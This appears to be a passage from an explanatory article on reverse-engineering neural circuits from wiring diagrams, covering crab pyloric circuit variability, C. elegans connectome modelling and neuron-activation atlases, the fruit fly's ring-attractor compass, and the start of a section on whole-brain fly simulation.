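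Direct measurements also point to something between the two positions. Szűcs and Selverston listed several currents whose standard deviation across animals was less than 30% of the average, along with potassium currents that varied three- or fourfold. They suspected that some of this variation came from the neurons' recent activity and from measurement error. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reported two- to sixfold ranges for many of the important parameters and suggested that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution. Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues (2009), in *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, studied neurons that drive the crab's heart and found three- to ninefold differences in the amounts of the RNA that cells use to make ion channels. The levels for many pairs of channels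 rose and fell together, so the cells were not setting each one independently.

Anwar, Martinez and colleagues (2022) measured channel currents and synaptic inputs in the same LP neurons from 19 crabs (*Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics*). Both varied a lot, and the researchers found no sign that a particular synaptic feature compensated for a particular channel current. They then cut LP neurons off from their usual inputs and used a computer to supply 80 artificial ones. The input features that most affected when LP fired varied least between crabs. The animals seem to tightly control what matters for the rhythm's timing and let other things vary.

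Even if the dispute were settled and every lobster turned out to have identical conductances, researchers could not infer them from the rhythm, because other combinations would fit it equally well. Variation between animals adds another difficulty, because researchers can rarely measure everything in one animal. They combine measurements from many, and an average of working circuits may not work. Suppose a rhythm needed two conductances whose product was 16. One animal could have 2 and 8 and another 8 and 2, but their averages would be 5 and 5, with a product of 25.

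### Why a map of synapses is not enough

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) tested how much the pyloric rhythm depends on synaptic strengths and how much on the ion channels that a connectome mostly misses. The researchers added a ninth current, which neuromodulators activate, to each cell in the three-cell model of 2004. They used a genetic algorithm, a form of simulated evolution like Thompson's, to produce 100 circuits with similar rhythms but widely different conductances.

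In some tests they changed all 27 of each circuit's intrinsic conductances (the cells' own) by random amounts, and in others only the seven synaptic ones. The largest changes removed a conductance or doubled it. A program trained on 1,200 hand-labelled examples classified whether the rhythm survived. The 100 circuits differed in how much change they tolerated, but all were more sensitive to changes in intrinsic conductances than in synaptic ones.

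The comparison is a little uneven, since changing 27 numbers offers more chances to break something than changing seven. However, the researchers also varied conductances two at a time in two of the circuits and got the same general result. They are more cautious about other brain regions. All the synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, and strengthening an inhibitory synapse has less and less effect once the receiving cell is close to its lowest voltage. Synapses might matter more in a circuit dominated by excitation.

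For this circuit, at least, a perfect map of synaptic strengths would supply only seven of the model's 34 conductances, and the rhythm is less sensitive to those seven than to the rest. In the 2004 simulations, five circuits with the same synaptic strengths but different neurons behaved in five different ways, so knowing the synapses alone would not have been enough to predict what each circuit would do. One produced a normal rhythm, another produced the bursts in the wrong order, and in a third two of the three cells fell silent.

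### One wiring diagram, several rhythms

Even a complete list of one animal's conductances would describe the circuit only at one moment, because neuromodulators keep changing them. More than 100 axons enter the stomatogastric ganglion from elsewhere in the nervous system, and by 1989 researchers had identified 12 transmitters in them. Cutting off this input slows or stops the rhythm. Harris-Warrick reports that adding dopamine, serotonin or octopamine alone to the dish can then restart it, but the three resulting rhythms differ in their speed, in which neurons take part and in when those neurons fire.

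Modulators can reconfigure the circuit by bringing a silent neuron into the rhythm or removing an active one from it. Dopamine, for example, makes one type of isolated pyloric neuron burst, silences two other types and makes the rest fire steadily.

Neuromodulators can also strengthen or weaken synapses, and in one case they reverse a connection's effect. The PD neurons inhibit a neuron called IC through a chemical synapse, but a gap junction also links the cells and tends to make their voltages rise together. PD activity excites IC when dopamine weakens the chemical synapse and inhibits IC when octopamine strengthens it. Both connections are present in either case, so anatomy alone doesn't show which effect PD will have.

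Modulators can also change a neuron's intrinsic properties. A brief pulse of current has little effect on a cell called DG until serotonin and acetylcholine from a sensory neuron reach it, after which the same pulse sets off a long burst of spikes. Harris-Warrick concluded that the anatomy is "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding the circuit's output, and compared such networks to libraries of components from which modulators select. Extrasynaptic signalling makes anatomy insufficient in the worm *C. elegans* too.

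Modulators may also help explain how animals with different conductances produce similar rhythms. Schneider, Cronin and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, removed the natural modulators from crab ganglia and added one, two or three peptides, keeping the total concentration the same. The peptides act on different sets of neurons but switch on the same type of current. Combinations of peptides made the rhythms of different crabs more alike at a moderate concentration, but not at very low or very high ones. The peptides did not make isolated LP neurons more alike, so the effect probably depends on interactions within the circuit. A model that left out the modulators could therefore be wrong about both the average rhythm and the differences between animals.

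### What heat and acid reveal

Crabs live in water whose temperature varies widely, and warming alters every channel and synapse. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) reports that the pyloric rhythm speeds up with warming over a broad range of temperatures, while each neuron keeps firing at the same point in the cycle. At still higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes", and it does so differently in different animals, even though their rhythms looked alike in the cold.

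Acidity has a similar effect. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, exposed crab ganglia to pH levels from 5.5 to 10.4. The rhythm generally survived from 6.1 to 8.8, even though ion channels are sensitive to pH within that range. Crabs differed greatly in how well they coped, and Haley and colleagues think this is probably because their similar rhythms came from different conductances. The inference is reasonable, since models with similar rhythms also respond differently when their conductances change.

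A circuit's response to a perturbation can reveal some of the information about its parameters that its normal rhythm hides. Onasch and Gjorgjieva built 7,690 model circuits, each with two neurons that inhibit each other and fire in turn. The circuits behaved alike until the researchers strengthened or weakened a type of channel, and then some kept their rhythm while others lost it. Particular combinations of conductances predicted which circuits would stay stable, even when the other conductances were unknown. Perturbations also test a copy more strictly than normal conditions do, because a model can match a crab's rhythm perfectly at 11 °C and still lose it at a temperature that the crab survives.

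## The worm C. elegans

*C. elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long, small enough for researchers to study its whole nervous system. Most individuals are hermaphrodites with exactly 302 neurons, and biologists have named every neuron and can find the same one in each worm. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published the worm's connectome. According to Scientific American, they drew the connections by hand with coloured pencils and charted about 5,000 synapses.

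Forty years later, no simulation of the whole worm reliably predicts what a living one will do. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still describes the exact relation between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved. The connectome lacks some of the data a simulation needs, so modellers had to guess it.

### What the connectome leaves out

The worm's connectome does not show how strong each connection is, how fast it acts, or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Modellers usually infer whether a connection excites or inhibits from the sending cell's transmitters and the receiving cell's receptors, but this can give the wrong answer. For example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD can inhibit the neuron AIY with glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide.

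The wiring diagram also lacks the neurons' intrinsic properties. Most of the worm's neurons don't spike, so standard models of spiking cells don't suit them, as Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz (2013) noted in *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations*. Also in 2013, Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder wrote that nobody could work out the dynamics of even two neurons from the wiring diagram.

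### OpenWorm

OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, tried to build the whole animal in software. Its contributors produced c302, which models the nervous system at several levels of detail; Sibernetic, which simulates the body moving through fluid; and Geppetto, a simulation platform. They also started a list of the ion channels in each neuron. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (Kim, Florman et al., 2025) reports that the project has not yet joined these tools into one framework or worked out how the body's movements feed back to the neurons.

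Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, praise OpenWorm but conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along". OpenWorm's researchers knew a good deal about the worm's muscles and the physics of swimming, but they had no experiments designed to measure how each neuron affects the others. Nobody could work that out from behaviour, because many different combinations of those effects can produce the same behaviour (degeneracy). Existing neural recordings were also hard to combine because laboratories stored them in different formats. Simeon, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) converted them to a common format in *Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data*.

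Kim and colleagues have since built a more integrated model called modWorm. It connects 279 neurons (leaving out the throat's own small network) to muscles and a two-dimensional body, with feedback from the body to the neurons. They did not fit the basic version to any behaviour. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a constant for that type of connection, and assumed that the transmitter GABA inhibits while glutamate and acetylcholine excite. When they injected current into the model's versions of neurons that drive movement in real worms, the simulated body crawled forwards or backwards, and well-timed extra stimuli made it turn.

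This is impressive for a model with so many guessed values, but realistic crawling is weak evidence that its neurons work like the worm's. Many different networks can make a body crawl, and one group has built a virtual animal with a worm's connectome and a fly's body. A stricter test would compare how each neuron responds when another becomes active, in the model and in a living worm.

### Activating neurons one at a time

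Randi, Sharma and colleagues made those measurements in Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton and reported them in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons all carried light-sensitive proteins, a calcium sensor and coloured markers that help identify each cell.

Randi and colleagues held each worm still, but awake, under a microscope for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds a computer chose a neuron, usually at random, and aimed a laser spot about the size of one cell at it for a fraction of a second. Meanwhile the microscope imaged the neurons in the worm's head twice a second. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, counting neuron A's effect on neuron B separately from B's effect on A.

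A neuron's activity can change without a stimulus, so the researchers compared each pair's responses with recordings made without stimulation. They called a pair functionally connected only if its responses were large and consistent, and set the threshold so that about 5% of the accepted pairs would be false alarms. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, met these criteria.

The 6% is a lower bound on the share of pairs that are functionally connected, because many of the other pairs were inconclusive. Randi and colleagues separately tested for evidence that one neuron did not affect another, and many pairs passed neither test. The same stimulus often produced a response in one trial and none in the next, and sometimes the response changed sign. The 6% also includes indirect effects, in which a signal passes through other neurons on its way. The functionally connected pairs were on average 2.1 steps apart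 in the connectome.

The worms were not entirely healthy, which is another reason for caution. The added genes and the drug that switched some of them on slowed the worms from about 0.15 to 0.02 millimetres a second, and their neurons may also have signalled abnormally.

### How badly the anatomical predictions failed

To find out what the connectome predicts, Randi and colleagues used a later version of Kunert and colleagues' model. They based the strength of each connection on synapse counts from four worms and its sign on gene expression. They then injected current into one model neuron at a time and recorded every other neuron's peak response.

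Neuron pairs for which the model predicted large responses tended to have larger measured responses than other pairs. But some pairs responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response, and many pairs joined by a synapse tested as having no functional connection. Across all pairs, the predicted response sizes had an R² below zero, meaning they were less accurate than predicting the average measured response for every pair.

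R² compares a set of predictions with a very simple alternative, which is to guess the average measured response for every pair:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors of guessing the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The model predicts voltages and the microscope measures calcium, so Randi and colleagues first multiplied all the predictions by the single number that gave the best fit. They did not add a constant, so a predicted voltage of zero always meant a predicted calcium response of zero.

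Suppose the model predicts 0 for one pair and 1 for another, but the measured responses are 3 and 1. The best multiplier is 1. The errors are then 3 and 0, and their squares add up to 9. Guessing the average, 2, for both pairs gives two errors of 1, whose squares add up to 2. R² is therefore 1 − 9/2, or −3.5.

The negative R² means that the average response would have been a better estimate of the size of a particular response than this model's prediction. Wiring and signalling are still related, since neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart.

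Wrong guesses about the strengths and signs of connections could have caused the failure, so Randi and colleagues fitted both to their own measurements, allowing only connections found in the connectome. Agreement improved but was still poor.

### Signals outside the synapses

Extrasynaptic signalling was another possible cause. Neurons store many of the chemicals involved, including peptides, dopamine and serotonin, in packets called dense-core vesicles. Randi and colleagues repeated their experiment on 18 mutant worms that lacked UNC-31, a protein that helps release the contents of these vesicles. A smaller proportion of pairs of neurons were functionally connected in the mutants, and the responses matched the anatomical predictions somewhat better, though still poorly.

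The clearest example was a neuron called RID. It has few outgoing synapses, all weak, and the model predicted that neurons called URX, ADL and AWB would not respond to it. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants their responses were weak or absent. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and rely on single synapses that appear in only one of the four mapped worms.

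Randi and colleagues then searched all their data for pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but passed the test for no connection in the mutants. They found 53 pairs that may communicate entirely outside synapses. In one pair, a throat neuron called M3L activates URYVL, although no synapse or gap junction joins them directly. The 53 pairs are only about 4% of the 1,310, but the search would have missed any pair that communicates both through synapses and outside them, or that had too little data.

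Neuroscientists had mostly thought of peptides as slow modulators, but in the worm some peptides activated other neurons in less than a second. Diffusion may work this quickly only because the worm is so small, and Randi and colleagues caution that it might be slower and reach less far in larger brains.

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps where extrasynaptic signals could travel by combining data on which neurons make each peptide with data on which neurons have a matching receptor. Neurons have more of these peptide links on average than synaptic ones, according to The Transmitter's *Plugging invisible gaps in the synaptic connectome*. But the links are only possible ones, because a cell with the right receptor may be too far away to respond, or the sender may rarely release the peptide.

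### Fitting the connectome to recordings

Leifer's group later found that the connectome was more useful than the 2023 results had suggested. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, first posted in 2024, Matthew Creamer and his colleagues built a model in which each neuron's activity depends on a weighted sum of other neurons' activity, plus random noise. A weight can be nonzero only where the connectome has a synapse. They fitted the weights to the recordings from the atlas instead of guessing them from synapse counts.

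The researchers tested the model by activating its neurons one at a time and comparing the responses with those of worms they had not used to fit it. Worms differ from one another, which limits how well any model can predict their responses. The model's predictions reached 92% of that limit. If the responses of two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.5, for example, a model could reach 92% with a correlation of only 0.46. The model also predicted the activity of neurons hidden from it, using the recorded activity of the others.

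When Creamer and his colleagues shuffled the connectome but kept the same number of connections, the model did much worse. This is strong evidence that signals largely follow the synapses. It also suggests that much of the 2023 failure came from the values and equations that modellers had added to the connectome. The earlier refitting had changed the strengths and signs of the connections but kept other assumptions of the old model.

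Adding connections that were not in the connectome did not improve the model. Leifer told The Transmitter, in *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, that "most signaling is happening along the wires". That may be true, but a model with adjustable weights can also imitate an extrasynaptic signal by strengthening an indirect wired route. RID has such routes to the neurons it reaches with peptides. A model that used the wired route instead would predict normal responses correctly but mispredict what happens when an experimenter silences a neuron along that route or blocks the peptide. Creamer himself thinks wireless signalling may be very important for individual connections, even if it accounts for a minority of the total.

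Other models also use recordings, but their tests vary in difficulty. In *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity* (2022), Mi, Xu and colleagues predicted the activity of neurons withheld from their model, and did so better with the connectome than without it. Boyden, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained artificial networks on recordings alone to predict activity at the next moment. The error fell by about the same amount each time the data doubled. However, calcium signals change slowly, so even a model that repeats the last value will often be nearly right.

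*Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* (2024) describes a model that predicts each neuron's activity from the past activity of the neurons that synapse onto it. Its developers activated a neuron called AVE in the model, starting from several moments in a real recording, and followed the effect on its partner AVA. Randi and colleagues stimulated AVE in living worms, so their data could be used to check the predicted effect.

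In *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Morrison and Young (2025) modelled 15 neurons that control whether the worm moves forwards or backwards. They fitted the strengths and signs of the synapses to 22 recordings. The model switches direction at nearly the same times as a real worm, but it receives the recorded activity of 112 other neurons throughout, so it generates only a small part of the worm's activity itself. In the published version of the study, they also simulated stimulating each of the 15 neurons and compared the results with Randi's measurements, which they had not used for fitting. This comparison can only be rough because the model's responses are steady levels during constant stimulation, while Randi's are averages over the 30 seconds after a brief pulse.

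Cohen and Dunkel (2026) wrote in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* that nobody yet had an end-to-end model for predicting behaviour from neural activity. Their model links 12 neurons to forward motion, reverse motion and two kinds of turn. They propose using it to steer worms by activating chosen neurons, which would be a demanding test on new data. But the model does not use the connectome or explain how the rest of the nervous system produces the activity of those 12 neurons.

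### A proposal to measure every neuron

Haspel and colleagues want to replace this patchwork with one complete set of measurements. More than thirty researchers signed the proposal, including Konrad Kording of the microprocessor study. Like the 6502's simulator, their model would need a rule for how each part responds to its inputs. For a neuron, they call this rule its input-output function. It gives the neuron's output for any combination of inputs, given their recent history and the state of the nervous system. The function would include extrasynaptic effects, because activating one neuron and recording another captures the effect whether or not it travels through synapses.

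One proposal is to breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive activator. Most worms would have one, two or three neurons that respond to light, in different combinations. Narrow channels would deliver paralysed worms to a microscope ten at a time. A flash of light would activate the neurons carrying the activator while the microscope recorded the whole nervous system about ten times a second. Software would identify the neurons, and a deep learning model would estimate their input-output functions from the pooled data. Finally, researchers would connect the model to a simulated body and environment.

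One such setup could process about 50,000 worms a year. Haspel and colleagues argue that this is enough to measure the effect of every neuron on every other, or about 90,000 pairs. They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that they need 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. (They give this as 250 days, but 900,000 seconds is 250 hours.)

Their criteria for success require much more than realistic crawling. A group of perhaps 1,000 simulated worms should respond to any stimulation as a group of real worms would, and vary as much as real worms do. The same model should move, feed, defecate and lay eggs, and switch between these behaviours as conditions change. The criteria also include male mating, which would require a second set of measurements because males have 385 neurons.

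The plan would probably produce a far better model than any that exists, but measuring 90,000 pairs of neurons is not enough to determine the input-output functions. If a neuron responds only when two others are active together, activating either one alone would have no effect, and a table of pairwise effects would show no connection. Haspel and colleagues recognise this problem and criticise earlier experiments for measuring only average, linear effects. Their random activators are meant to sample combinations of neurons as well.

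But the number of combinations grows quickly. The 302 neurons form 45,451 possible pairs and about 4.5 million possible groups of three. If each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being activated, about 27% of worms, or roughly 13,600 of the 50,000 tested in a year on one setup, would have exactly two activated neurons. Most pairs would therefore never be tested without other neurons also being active. More setups would help with pairs but not much with larger groups. The model would have to predict the effects of most combinations from the ones tested, which will work only if the worm's neurons combine their inputs in fairly simple ways. The simulation that Haspel and colleagues used to illustrate the method doesn't show whether this would work in the worm, because it used a linear network of 100 neurons, in which the effect of a combination is the sum of the separate effects.

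Researchers pooling data from thousands of worms would measure the effects of only a few neurons in each one. They would learn how much each effect varies between worms, but much less about which variations occur together. A simulated worm assembled from these separate measurements could therefore fail, as a model of a crab circuit built from averages can. Haspel and colleagues list this kind of covariation among their open questions.

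They also leave learning out of their minimum criteria because their recordings would last only minutes. That is a reasonable limit for a first attempt, but according to *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025), worms can learn within a one-minute trial and remember for up to a day. Repeated flashes might therefore change the functions that the researchers are trying to measure, and a model with fixed functions could not acquire a new memory.

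Nobody could repeat these experiments on a human brain, where a single cortical neuron can have around 10,000 inputs. Haspel and colleagues hope instead that studying the worm will show researchers how to predict input-output functions from connectomes that also record which molecules each cell contains. Researchers could make such maps of much larger brains without activating every neuron.

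## The fruit fly's compass circuit

Researchers still lack an algorithm-level account of most of the worm's behaviour, but they have one for a circuit in the fruit fly. The circuit tracks the fly's heading, the direction it is facing. Theorists had proposed largely the same mechanism for rats about twenty years before anyone watched it in a fly.

A fly can work out its heading from the sun or another landmark, but in darkness it has to rely on its own movements. If it faces north, then turns 90 degrees right and 30 degrees left, it ends up facing 60 degrees right of north. To track its heading this way, the fly's brain must store exactly one direction, hold it while the fly stands still, and shift it by the right amount at each turn. Small errors add up, so the stored heading drifts until the fly corrects it using a landmark.

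### The ring attractor theory

In 1984 James Ranck described cells in the rat brain that fire only when the head points in a particular direction, wherever the rat is. In the mid-1990s Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues proposed how such cells could work, in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*. The cells can be pictured in a ring, ordered by preferred direction. Neighbours excite each other and distant cells inhibit each other, so any pattern of activity settles into a single cluster, or bump, which is why theorists call the network a ring attractor. The bump's position on the ring represents the heading.

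Two other rings, made up of "rotation cells", move the bump, one for each direction of turn. A right rotation cell fires only if it receives input from the head direction cell at the same position on the circle while the balance organs signal a right turn. It then excites the head direction cells just to the right. The bump shifts there and activates the next rotation cells, and this repeats until the turn ends. Faster turns produce stronger signals, which move the bump faster.

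Skaggs and his colleagues drew the cells in a circle only for convenience and did not expect to find them arranged that way in a rat. They also warned that large irregularities in the connections between cells would make the bump stick at a few points.

### One turn around a ring of eight neurons

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use a simple version of the theory that fits in one equation:

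τ × dh_j/dt = −h_j + c + (1/N) × Σ_k [J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k) + v sin(θ_j − θ_k)] × r_k

Here h_j is the total input to neuron j, and dh_j/dt is its rate of change. The firing rate of neuron k is r_k, which equals h_k when h_k is positive and zero otherwise. N is the number of neurons, θ_j and θ_k are the preferred directions of neurons j and k, and Σ_k sums over all neurons k. The time constant τ, here 0.1 seconds, sets how quickly neurons respond, and c is a constant input to every neuron. J_I is negative and provides the broad inhibition. J_E sets the strength of the local connections, which excite neurons with preferred directions less than 90 degrees apart and inhibit those further apart. The turning signal is v, and the term containing it represents the effect of the rotation cells.

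In a ring of eight neurons, spaced 45 degrees apart, with J_E set to 4, suppose the north neuron fires at 100 (in arbitrary units), its two neighbours fire at 71, and the rest are silent. The J_E term gives the north neuron 4/8 × (100 + 0.71 × 71 + 0.71 × 71), or about 100, which is just enough to keep it firing at 100. The same calculation gives the northeast neuron 71, the east neuron 0 and the south neuron −100, so the bump maintains itself. Its size settles where the broad inhibition cancels c.

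Now the animal turns right, and v becomes 1. The sine term adds about 18 to the northeast neuron's input, subtracts 18 from the northwest neuron's and leaves the north neuron's unchanged. The east neuron gains 25 and starts to fire. After about a third of a second the bump has moved one position. If the turn stops at any stage, the bump stays where it is, even between two neurons:

| Where the turn stops | Northwest | North | Northeast | East | Other four |
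|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing north | 71 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | 35 | 85 | 85 | 35 | 0 |
| Facing northeast | 0 | 71 | 100 | 71 | 0 |

### Watching the bump

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman, of the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, saw such a bump in the fly. *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* describes their experiment. They fixed a fly's head in place under a microscope and let the fly walk on a foam ball floating on air. A curved screen around the fly showed a bright stripe that moved as the fly turned the ball. They used calcium imaging to record the compass neurons, also called EPG neurons. Each neuron has its dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, in one wedge of a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body.

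In all 15 flies, a single bump about 80 degrees wide travelled around the doughnut as the fly turned. A more complicated scene also produced one bump of about the same width, so the neurons were not simply mapping what the fly saw. The angle between the bump and the stripe differed from fly to fly. When the researchers suddenly moved the stripe by 60 or 120 degrees, the bump usually followed.

Another 11 flies walked in complete darkness. The bump still tracked their turns, though errors built up. It also persisted through 499 pauses, which lasted 6.7 seconds on average and sometimes more than 30. The bump's average change in position during a pause was close to zero, although the standard deviation was about 44 degrees. These results fitted a ring attractor, but Seelig and Jayaraman called them only suggestive, because each neuron might have kept itself firing without help from its neighbours.

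### Moving the bump with light

The next step was to perturb the circuit. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) gave the compass neurons a light-sensitive channel as well as a calcium sensor. While a tethered fly beat its wings, they aimed a laser at one of eight places on the doughnut for about a second. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared. After they turned the laser off, the new bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away.

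The old bump disappeared, so each neuron was not simply keeping itself active. The compass neurons were also not merely copying a bump held elsewhere in the brain, because the new bump would not then have lasted. The bump drifted gradually to nearby positions, as a ring attractor predicts. A circuit in which every neuron suppresses all the others equally would also allow only one bump, but that bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away.

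Kim and colleagues also tested the pattern of connections. In a model with cosine connections, like the equation above, making the bump jump halfway round the ring takes stronger input than making it jump a quarter of the way. In a model with short-range excitation and uniform inhibition, both jumps take the same input. In flies, the laser power needed did not differ significantly between the two distances, and the strength of the input also matched the short-range model better. The cosine equation therefore captures the algorithm but probably not the exact pattern of connections. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman called the fly's circuit "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

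### Wiring that matches the theory

The theory also requires rotation cells. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* identified neurons that fit this role, carrying turning signals and moving the bump in darkness. These shift neurons, called PEN neurons, form two groups, one for each direction of turn. They receive input from compass neurons and send output to compass neurons one step round the ring. *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* also found one loop that could hold the bump and another that could shift it. Δ7 neurons supply broad inhibition.

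A later theoretical paper, *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026), finds that the most efficient way to move a bump is to excite the neurons ahead of it and reduce the input to those behind it, as the sine term does. The two groups of shift neurons can do this because their inputs balance when the fly is still.

A 2025 experiment also connected the bump to steering. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes flies that were walking steadily in one direction when researchers briefly stimulated their shift neurons. The bump jumped, as if the fly had been knocked off course, and the fly typically turned to compensate. In 40% of trials, this turn brought the bump back to its original position.

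### How so few neurons hold a continuous heading

The fly's compass seemed too small for the theory. Modellers usually assumed that a ring attractor needs a very large number of neurons, because in a small ring the bump slides towards a few favoured positions. The fly's compass neurons divide the circle into only 8 or 16 directions. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* simulated the circuits of a fly and a locust, and three seconds after the input stopped, the bump had settled near one of a limited set of positions.

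Noorman and colleagues looked for this effect in ten flies walking in darkness, each for up to 100 minutes. They found no sign of favoured positions, and in several flies the bump followed even slow turns. The recordings can't rule out small effects, since calcium signals are slow and a fly on a ball lacks some normal feedback from its body. But the bump moved much more smoothly than modellers had expected from the number of neurons.

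They then showed mathematically that a ring of just four neurons can store any heading. In the table above, a neuron on one side of the bump stops firing just as another starts on the opposite side. Between these changes, the same four neurons are active, and when J_E is exactly 4, activity can shift among them without the bump being pulled back or pushed onward. A ring of N neurons has N − 3 such values of J_E. For eight neurons, they are about 2.16, 2.67, 4, 8 and 27.3.

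The bump drifts at other values. By Noorman and colleagues' formula, a 1% error in J_E would make the bump in the eight-neuron example drift at about 1.4 degrees a second until it reached one of eight resting places. Larger rings tolerate larger errors and more noise. Nobody knows whether the fly tunes its connections this finely. The real bump drifts less than the model predicts, and Noorman and colleagues suggest that the neurons' intrinsic properties, which the model omits, may help hold it steady.

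### An algorithm without a working copy

Researchers can explain how the compass works without being able to copy a particular fly's version of it. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) took the circuit, which had 409 to 434 neurons per fly, from the connectomes of four flies and trained a model based on each one to remember a heading. The trained models were off by no more than 1.6 degrees, but changing all the weights by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. When they moved the trained settings to another fly's connectome, the typical error was close to the 90 degrees expected from guessing.

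Even using a different method to detect synapses in images of the same fly's brain broke a model. Refitting about thirty numbers, one for each cell type, still left a median error of 61 degrees in that case and 57 degrees for a different fly. Part of this fragility comes from the training, which rewarded precision under perfect conditions. Models trained with noise were less affected by changed weights but were also less accurate. Living flies' compasses work even though their wiring differs too, so each fly probably adjusts its own circuit in ways that a connectome doesn't show.

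*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) simulated 155 of these neurons under many plausible settings of the unmeasured physiology, and compared the real wiring with two kinds of shuffled wiring. In 46% to 49% of the settings, the real wiring was better at turning velocity signals into movements of the bump. It was worse in 9% or fewer, and made little difference in the rest. So the wiring makes the right computation more likely, but whether the circuit performs it also depends on the physiology.

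Parts of the algorithm are also still unresolved. The 1990s theory proposed that landmarks come to control the bump through learning, as visual cells strengthen their connections to whichever head direction cells are active. The fly seems to get the same result by weakening inhibition. Its visual neurons inhibit the compass neurons, and *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* describes the leading idea that these synapses weaken when both cells are active, so the bump forms where inhibition is lowest. This would require the compass neuron to send a signal back across the synapse, and nobody has identified that signal. In tethered flight, Kim and colleagues found that the bump rarely followed the fly's turns in darkness, possibly because tethering removes the normal feedback from its balance organs. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* reports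 that flies can keep to a preferred direction for that long, but it has not yet been possible in those experiments to silence the compass neurons and test their role in the behaviour.

### Why reverse engineering worked here

The greatest advantage was probably that the theory came first. Jonas and Kording could not tell from their methods what to look for in the microprocessor, but Jayaraman's group knew what a ring attractor should do and which other explanations to rule out. They could check for a single bump of activity that persists, shifts with turns and suppresses competing bumps.

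Heading is also an unusually convenient variable because it is a single number that experimenters can measure from outside the animal and change by rotating a scene. A compass must work equally well in every direction, which favours a circuit built from the same unit repeated around a circle. That may be why this circuit evolved to be so orderly, unlike Thompson's tangled tone detector. The design is also widespread. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* reports compass neurons of nearly identical shape in six insect species.

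The layout also helped, because the dendrites form a ring in the order of the directions they represent. Under the microscope, the researchers could watch the bump of activity move around this ring as the fly's heading changed. If the same neurons had been scattered through the brain with the same connections, the bump would have been much harder to recognise. Genetic tools let the researchers put sensors and light-sensitive channels specifically into the compass neurons, so they could test whether these cells caused the effects they had seen.

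Few other circuits have all of these advantages. For most brain regions, nobody knows which variables the neurons represent or has a theory precise enough to test. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* recommends insects because researchers can study their small brains one neuron at a time. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, adds that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and largely determines what a circuit does, whereas much of the function of mammalian cortex comes from learning. Even the cells behind the rat's sense of direction, which inspired the theory of the fly's compass, are spread over several brain areas, and researchers have not been able to map the connections between them.

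## Simulating the whole fruit fly brain from its wiring

Researchers have a wiring diagram of the fly's brain, but for most of the brain they have no theory like the one that explained its compass. Several groups have therefore simulated every neuron in the diagram, connected as the diagram shows, to see how much of the fly's behaviour appears.

### Maps of the adult fly

In October 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. People spent about 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing, according to Mineault. The map stops at the neck, so it doesn't show how the brain's commands reach the neurons that move the legs and wings. Those neurons are in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

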